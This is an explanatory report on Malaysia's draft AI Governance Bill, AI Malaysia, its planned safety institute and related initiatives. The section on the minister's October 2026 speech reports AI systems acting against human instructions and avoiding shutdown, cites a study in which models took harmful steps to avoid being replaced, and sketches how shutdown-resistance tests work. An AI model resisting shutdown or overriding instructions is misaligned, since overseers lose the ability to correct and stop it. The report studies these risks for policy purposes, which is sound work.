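The division makes sense, because a fake intimate picture harms its victim whatever software produced it. It works less well against someone who downloads a free foreign model and makes deepfakes at home. That person could probably claim the bill's personal-use exemption, and the model's developer may have no office in Malaysia. Only the existing laws would then help much, and enforcing them is mostly the job of the police and MCMC, not Gobind's ministry.

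### A companion chatbot used by children

Suppose a foreign company trains a language model, a Malaysian start-up uses it to build a companion chatbot for teenagers, and a chain of tuition centres gives the app to its pupils. NAIO's proposals would probably apply as follows, although this is an inference from its definitions.

The foreign company is a developer because it trained the model. The start-up is a developer because it adapted the model, and a deployer because it decides who can use the app and on what terms. The tuition chain is also a deployer. All three would have to give due regard to the principles, but the pupils and their parents would have no duties because their use is personal.

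The personal-use exemption needs careful drafting. A companion chatbot is made for personal and recreational use, so if the exemption covered the system as well as the person using it, the start-up could argue that the law did not apply to its app.

The app would fall into the high-risk tier because a chatbot could foreseeably encourage a distressed child to self-harm, even though nobody built it to hurt children. The start-up would have to assess and document the danger, monitor the app and arrange human oversight, perhaps by having trained staff review worrying conversations. The tuition chain would need to supervise how its pupils use the app. If the final law includes the promised duty of care, each company would also have to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

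| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot encourages a child to hurt herself, and she does | Yes | Bodily injury |
| The same conversation takes place, but a parent steps in | Yes | Near miss |
| The safety filter fails overnight and no child is hurt | Probably | Failure that could cause injury |
| A child becomes so attached that he stops seeing friends | Unclear | Emotional dependence is not one of the four harms |

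Gobind has singled out the last case. On 24 November he told Parliament that Malaysia was developing crisis protocols and mandatory response mechanisms for users' safety and well-being, particularly in high-risk areas, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). These measures would respond to patterns of risk found by monitoring each sector, including the risk that AI companions make children emotionally dependent. The Health Ministry would cover mental health, and the Women, Family and Community Development Ministry would cover social protection.

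In the start-up's case, a single report would probably go to the regulator, while a series of similar reports could lead the ministries to impose a protocol on all companion apps. The protocol might require a chatbot to end a conversation with a suicidal child and direct the child to a helpline. This is a guess, because Gobind has not said what the protocols would contain or whether the bill would have to become law first.

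The protocols rely partly on incident reports, but companies might not have to report emotional dependence. Rahmat Lim & Partners describe the list of harms as non-exhaustive, so the ministry could fix this by adding psychological harm.

### Responses to the consultation

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for enterprise software companies, wants a narrower bill. BSA (2026) recommended clearer definitions of each party's role, protection for confidential technical information, and incident reporting only for high-risk uses. It also asked for another consultation on the draft text, which is reasonable because companies can't judge a duty properly until they see its wording.

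The Medical Protection Society, which supports more than 4,000 healthcare professionals in Malaysia, welcomed the bill in *Proposed AI Governance Bill a vital step* but called for more clarity on liability. A doctor who follows a mistaken AI diagnosis needs to know whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer will be liable. CyberPeace called the government's aim of completing the bill in 2026 "an aggressive timeline for a law this broad" in *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It*.

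An advocate quoted in The Star's *AI Bill to iron out usage* (2026) had also supported a law before the consultation, arguing that clear rules would build the trust investors need and that women and children are often the first victims of AI misuse.

The ministry does not appear to have replied individually to BSA or the Medical Protection Society. Gobind's general statements answer some of the points:

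- **Incident reporting.** In November he was still promising a reporting mechanism and did not mention limiting it to high-risk uses, as BSA wants.
- **Inconsistent sector rules.** He said the bill's mechanisms would work through existing sectoral channels to avoid overlap. This deals with duplication, but two sectors could still set different rules.
- **Liability.** His principle that responsibility falls on whoever develops, provides, operates or uses AI could include the doctor, the hospital and the developer all at once. It gives the Medical Protection Society no clear answer.

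In November 2025, Gobind responded to fears of overregulation by saying, "We do not want laws that limit innovation." Bernama's *AI Legislative Framework To Be Presented To Cabinet In June 2026* (2025) reported that he planned to leave some matters to standards or regulations and others without any legislation. The sandbox and the lighter rules for low-risk systems fit that promise, but the definition of high risk does not, because it could bring many ordinary products under the heavier duties. Unless the ministry narrows that definition, the bill would probably slow some companies down. That may be worth accepting for safer medical or welfare systems, but it is hard to justify for software that writes advertisements.

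### The timetable

The expected date has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025, the target for the framework was the second half of 2026, according to Newswav's *Govt to table AI regulatory framework by second half next year*. On 8 October 2025, Gobind told Parliament that the law would define categories of harm and require incident reports (Abu Bakar, 2025, *Malaysia preparing risk-based AI law to address rising harms, minister says*).

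On 24 November 2025, Gobind said drafting of the bill was nearly complete, according to The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025). He also said that day that he hoped to present the framework to Cabinet by June 2026. In February, he expected to table the bill that year.

The drafting was almost certainly less advanced than he had suggested. MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill* sought consultants to help prepare the draft, with proposals due on 14 April 2026. The job included finding gaps in existing law and comparing other countries' rules, which are tasks for the start of a project.

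In July, officials and outsiders still disagreed about the bill's progress. Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil said the government was finalising it and would table it after consulting ministries, agencies and Cabinet (Haizan, 2026, *Kerajaan Bakal Bentang RUU AI, Fahmi Mahu Teknologi Berkembang Tanpa Jejas Keselamatan*). Two days later, Access Partnership said the bill was still in a "pre-drafting phase", with formal drafting due between August and October and the bill due in Parliament in November or December.

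Gobind said on 10 September that he expected to table the bill that quarter or, at the latest, in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By 5 October the expected date was early 2027. The government was still drafting the bill on 28 October, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. Gobind does not seem to have explained the delay publicly, but the late hiring of consultants and the July consultation probably account for much of it.

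If Gobind tables the bill by March 2027, companies might have to comply by early 2028. That estimate assumes the same pace as the amendments to the Personal Data Protection Act, whose last provisions took effect almost 11 months after tabling. The AI bill could take longer because the government would also have to set up the new authority.

An early election, which the coalition dispute of September 2026 made more plausible, could disrupt this schedule. Even without one, Parliament's five-year term ends in December 2027. The Federal Constitution protects pending bills from lapsing when a session of Parliament ends, but not when Parliament dissolves. A bill still before either house would then lapse, and the next government would have to table it again. If Parliament dissolved before the bill was tabled, a new Cabinet could rewrite the draft or abandon it.

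## What is the ministry building to make AI safe, and what risks does Gobind name?

On 28 October 2026 Gobind closed the Dewan Rakyat debate on his ministry's part of the 2027 budget. He said the government recognised the risks of autonomous AI, including systems that act against human instructions and avoid being switched off, and cited reports by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. According to Astro Awani, he said that because of these risks, AI ethics and safety needed to be strengthened to protect national sovereignty.

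Gobind does not appear to have named a particular report, and Anthropic has published several that would fit. The best match is probably its 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", which found that AI models in simulated workplaces sometimes disobeyed instructions or took harmful steps to avoid being replaced.

### A change of emphasis

Gobind had previously talked mostly about people misusing AI. In March 2026 he warned of deepfakes, impersonation, scams, financial fraud and misinformation, according to the Ministry of Digital's *My-AI Standards To Anchor Trusted AI Development And Address Deepfake Risk* (2026). In June he presented the AI Governance Bill as a preventive layer against deepfakes. His three themes at the launch of AI Malaysia in July were "Awareness, Access and Adoption", according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*.

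He had touched on loss of control before. Twentytwo13 quoted him in a headline as saying that standards must be clearly defined in a world where systems can "think" for themselves. When asked on another occasion about a "kill switch" for AI used in cybersecurity, he answered in general terms that the government was setting up structures to identify risks, monitoring the technology and enforcing existing laws, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia in final stages of National AI Action Plan*.

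The October speech therefore changed emphasis more than substance. Gobind named a new danger but no new measure to deal with it. He still said the bill would focus on impersonation and false information, and the three technical initiatives he listed in support of it were already public. According to law firms' summaries, the July consultation proposals have no separate rule for systems that resist shutdown. A substantive change might be requiring developers to prove, before release, that an operator can always stop the system.

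Singapore acted earlier, releasing a governance framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in January 2026, according to the consultancy KPMG.

### From NAIO to AI Malaysia

Cabinet approved the National AI Office on 28 August 2024 and Anwar launched it on 12 December, according to AI Malaysia's *About NAIO*. The office began as a temporary unit hosted by MyDIGITAL. Its first head, Shamsul Izhan Abdul Majid, had been chief technology and innovation officer at the communications regulator MCMC.

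ABI Research's *Malaysia's First AI Office Established to Regulate Policy and Guide Innovation* lists the seven things NAIO set out to deliver: a five-year action plan, a regulatory framework, faster adoption of AI, a code of ethics, an impact study for government, a report on national trends, and work on datasets. The action plan and the code now exist, and the regulatory framework became the AI Governance Bill.

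Anwar launched AI Malaysia Berhad on 28 July 2026 as NAIO's permanent successor. AI Malaysia describes NAIO as an "incubation office" and itself as the national lead agency for AI, with six functions:

- strategy, policy and foresight
- coordinating the National AI Action Plan 2026–2030
- governance, trust and assurance
- international partnerships
- developing skills and other national capabilities
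- the Malaysia AI Safety Institute.

"Berhad" is the Malaysian label for a public company. AI Malaysia is therefore a company under the ministry, and Parliament has not passed an Act giving it powers of its own. It can advise, coordinate and publish guidance, but it cannot fine an AI developer or force one to hand over a model for testing. Being a company may help it recruit specialists, since companies can usually pay them more than the civil service does.

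Its coordinating role is also limited. During the October debate, the MP Willie Mongin raised the need to teach schoolchildren about AI risks. Gobind replied that his ministry would work with others on learning modules, and that those discussions would begin at AI Malaysia. The Education Ministry would still have to make any changes to what schools teach.

The company took some time to start work. Its board first met on 11 September and approved a charter and interim limits on who can make which decisions, according to Astro Awani's *Tadbir urus AI perlu pacu, bukan halang inovasi* (2026). Aireen Omar chairs the board. Arzumy Md Yusof became chief executive on 23 November, according to Astro Awani's *AI Malaysia lantik Arzumy Md Yusof sebagai Ketua Pegawai Eksekutif*. He previously ran Fave Asia Technologies, a digital payments business, and helped found the Malaysian technology companies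 Billplz and SAYS. His background suits him better to spreading AI through the economy than to testing it for danger, so the choice of a head for the safety institute will matter a good deal.

The government does not appear to have published a budget for AI Malaysia. Malay Mail reported that NAIO received RM10 million in the 2025 budget to start up. The Vibes put NAIO's 2026 allocation at RM20 million, slightly above the figure Gobind gave.

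### The AI Safety Institute

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that evaluates the safety of the most advanced AI models (Khoo, 2025, *How Malaysia could take the lead in ASEAN AI Safe*). MY-AISafe is the name of Malaysia's institute, not of a testing tool, though Gobind listed it in October as one of three technical initiatives.

The government announced the institute at the July launch, and in September AI Malaysia's board still listed setting it up as a priority. On 24 November Gobind told Parliament that the government was "developing" it, according to Xinhua. He said it would research, test and assess AI safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for every sector that needs them. The institute would have an advisory role and, GovInsider adds, would give regulators and organisations technical help in evaluating AI.

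For now, the institute is best regarded as a plan. Neither Gobind nor AI Malaysia appears to have announced a director, staff numbers or a separate budget for it, or an agreement with any AI company for access to its models.

The missing resources matter because of the danger Gobind described. To test whether a model resists shutdown, researchers typically give it a task in a simulated computer system, include information that an operator is about to stop it, and watch whether it complies or interferes. They repeat the test many times with different wording because the wording may change how the model behaves. A small team could run such tests on models that are already on sale. Testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation, and most leading developers are American or Chinese companies with little reason to give Malaysia early access unless a law requires it or a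 large customer asks for it.

The institute could be useful without early access. It could check how well foreign models handle Malay, for example, or whether a chatbot responds safely to a distressed Malaysian teenager. KPMG warned that models trained mainly on foreign legal and language data may misread Malaysian contracts and the nuances of Malay. Developers abroad are unlikely to test for these problems thoroughly, and testing for them would cost the institute far less than trying to match the larger institutes' work on frontier models.

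### The standards platform and the code of ethics

Gobind launched **MY-AI Standards** on 10 March 2026, a website where organisations can find more than 80 international AI standards and supporting material in one place. CyberSecurity Malaysia built it with NAIO, according to The Sun Daily's *M’sia launches MY-AI standards to combat deepfakes and build trust* (2026). The Department of Standards Malaysia and SIRIM, a state-owned research and certification company, supported the work.

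A standard is a written set of requirements or good practices. A hospital buying a diagnostic system might use the platform to find a standard on AI risk management, ask the supplier to follow it, and check the supplier's records against it. The platform helps the hospital find the standard, but it does not test the system or certify that it is safe. AI Malaysia's *AI Governance & Policy* describes the platform as a source of references to help organisations adopt recognised practices.

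The ministry said the standards would help reduce AI-enabled fraud by making AI systems more transparent and traceable. CRN Asia's *Malaysia's MY-AI Standards takes aim at the country’s online fraud crisis* reports 67,735 online crime cases and more than RM2.7 billion in losses between January and November 2025, or about RM40,000 per case. Criminals will not follow a voluntary standard, but the platform could help indirectly if banks and AI companies use it to make their systems harder to abuse.

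KPMG reports that the government gave the platform 12 months to show progress, so its deadline is March 2027. The government's approach has three phases, starting with standards, followed by regulation and compliance, and then legislation and enforcement.

The **AI Code of Ethics (AICE)** is a guide for organisations that want to apply the seven principles of the 2024 national AI guidelines. The principles are fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. AI Malaysia's *Voluntary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Code Of Ethics (AICE)* calls it an "operational bridge" between those principles and the design, development and deployment of AI. Anyone can download it in English or Malay after filling in a form.

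The code is "non-binding", so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Following it may still help a company prepare for the AI Governance Bill, since both include transparency, accountability and safety. But the five principles NAIO proposed for the bill are worded differently and don't fully match the code's, so a company might have to revise its procedures once the law is final.

| Initiative | What it does | State in early December 2026 | Who must use it |
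|---|---|---|---|
| MY-AI Standards | Directs organisations to AI standards | Running | Nobody |
| AICE | Helps organisations apply ethical principles | Published | Nobody |
| MY-AISafe | Would research, test and assess AI risks | In development | Nobody |

Malaysia therefore has published guidance on AI but little visible capacity to check whether anyone follows it. KPMG's experience with large companies suggests this is a weakness. KPMG says that most already have AI policies but few can show that their controls work continuously across all the AI they use, including tools employees adopt without permission.

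### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Gobind has also promoted AI safety through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In January 2025 he told the region's digital ministers in Bangkok that Malaysia would lead the creation of an ASEAN AI Safety Network. The ministers endorsed the project, and his ministry consulted the member states and studied its feasibility through MyDIGITAL. Malaysia had already set aside money for the network in its 2025 budget, according to MyDIGITAL's *Budget 2025 Accelerates Malaysia’s Transformation in AI* (2024).

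ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network at their Kuala Lumpur summit in October 2025, when Malaysia held the chair. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) says that "once formally operational" the network will support two existing groups of officials, one on digital policy and one on AI governance. It is supposed to promote safety research, train people and help members adopt AI safely. The description doesn't suggest that the network will have the power to inspect companies or bind governments.

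The declaration did not bring the network into operation. The ministry envisioned a permanent secretariat hosted by Malaysia, and MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia and WEF Drive ASEAN’s Next Leap in AI Governance* (2025) gave Kuala Lumpur as its location. It is unclear whether the secretariat has opened or who would pay for it in the long run.

A regional network could help smaller countries by sharing test results, because each would otherwise have to test the same foreign models alone. Common rules will be harder to agree on. Vietnam passed a dedicated AI law in December 2025, the first in ASEAN, while Singapore has issued a framework for agents and Malaysia is still drafting its bill. Malaysia would probably gain influence if its own safety institute had results to share.

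### Data sovereignty and the AI cloud

Data sovereignty is a country's control over data about its people and institutions, including which laws apply to that data and who can access it. In his October speech, Gobind said Malaysia should take a "pragmatic" and strategic approach to it, with controls that are meaningful, reasonable and proportionate to the risk and the national interest. He wanted to protect citizens' data while keeping the country open to international trade, cross-border cooperation and innovation.

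This seems to rule out a requirement to store all data in Malaysia. A retailer might keep its sales records on a foreign cloud service, for example, while the government kept defence records at home. The approach fits the amended privacy law's looser rules on sending data abroad and Malaysia's wish for foreign companies to build data centres there. It is difficult to decide which data is too important to leave the country, and Gobind gave no list.

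Gobind pointed to a "Sovereign AI Cloud", planned under the 2027 budget, for the state's most important information. According to the think tank ISIS Malaysia (2025), such a cloud would keep data in the country and let organisations train, store and run AI models under Malaysian law.

The plan probably continues the RM2 billion project that Anwar gave to MCMC in the 2026 budget. Gobind does not seem to have given a new sum or said which ministry will run it.

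Owning the servers would solve only part of the problem. KPMG argues that a sovereign cloud does not produce sovereign AI if foreigners still control the models, data and talent. It compares this to telecoms, where Malaysia invested heavily in towers and fibre but did not gain control of the platforms and services that run on them. The cloud would also do little about the autonomous behaviour that Gobind raised in the same speech. Officials could cut off a model that runs on their own machines, which is a real advantage, but hosting it in Malaysia would not make it more likely to follow instructions.

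### The ministry's double role

Gobind's ministry is also adding AI to public services. In August 2026 he announced an AI agent for the MyGOV Malaysia app, which his National Digital Department runs. The agent is meant to make it easier to deal with government agencies online, according to The Star's *MyGOV gets AI agent to make government services easier, says Gobind* (2026).

An agent that helps someone renew a document is far less dangerous than the systems Gobind described to Parliament in October, but it could still do harm. For example, it could wrongly tell a widow that she doesn't qualify for a payment, causing her to miss the deadline. The department would probably count as a deployer under the AI Governance Bill, but it might not have to report the mistake because financial loss is not among the four harms that NAIO listed. Until the bill becomes law, the ministry decides for itself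 how thoroughly to test the agent.

AI Malaysia has the same double role. It works on the bill and houses the safety institute, but it must also deliver its *National AI Action Plan 2026*, which contains 28 national initiatives. The plan aims for 300,000 to 500,000 new AI-related jobs and 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points of extra economic growth a year. At the July launch, Anwar offered three months of free access to premium AI tools to young people who complete a government AI course, with a target of 100,000 people.

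One objection is that an organisation judged on adoption has a reason to play down risks. If the institute found a serious fault in a system the action plan relied on, its staff would have to report it to a company whose success depends on the rollout. KPMG raised a related concern when it asked whether Malaysia's governance and skills were keeping pace with its spending on infrastructure.

AI Malaysia holds that safety and adoption support each other. After its first board meeting, it said governance should help innovation rather than obstruct it, because businesses and public bodies will use AI more widely if they have confidence in it. Gobind argues that the country needs an institution like AI Malaysia to provide specialist knowledge of AI's effectiveness and risks. A practical reason to keep safety and adoption work in one body is that Malaysia has few AI specialists and could struggle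 to staff two.

This is a good answer for most everyday decisions, where a safer product is also easier to sell. It is weaker when a test result means a popular service should be delayed or withdrawn. The ministry could reduce the conflict by giving the safety institute its own budget and the right to publish results without AI Malaysia's approval. It could also place the bill's proposed Central AI Authority outside the company. Gobind does not appear to have committed to any of these.
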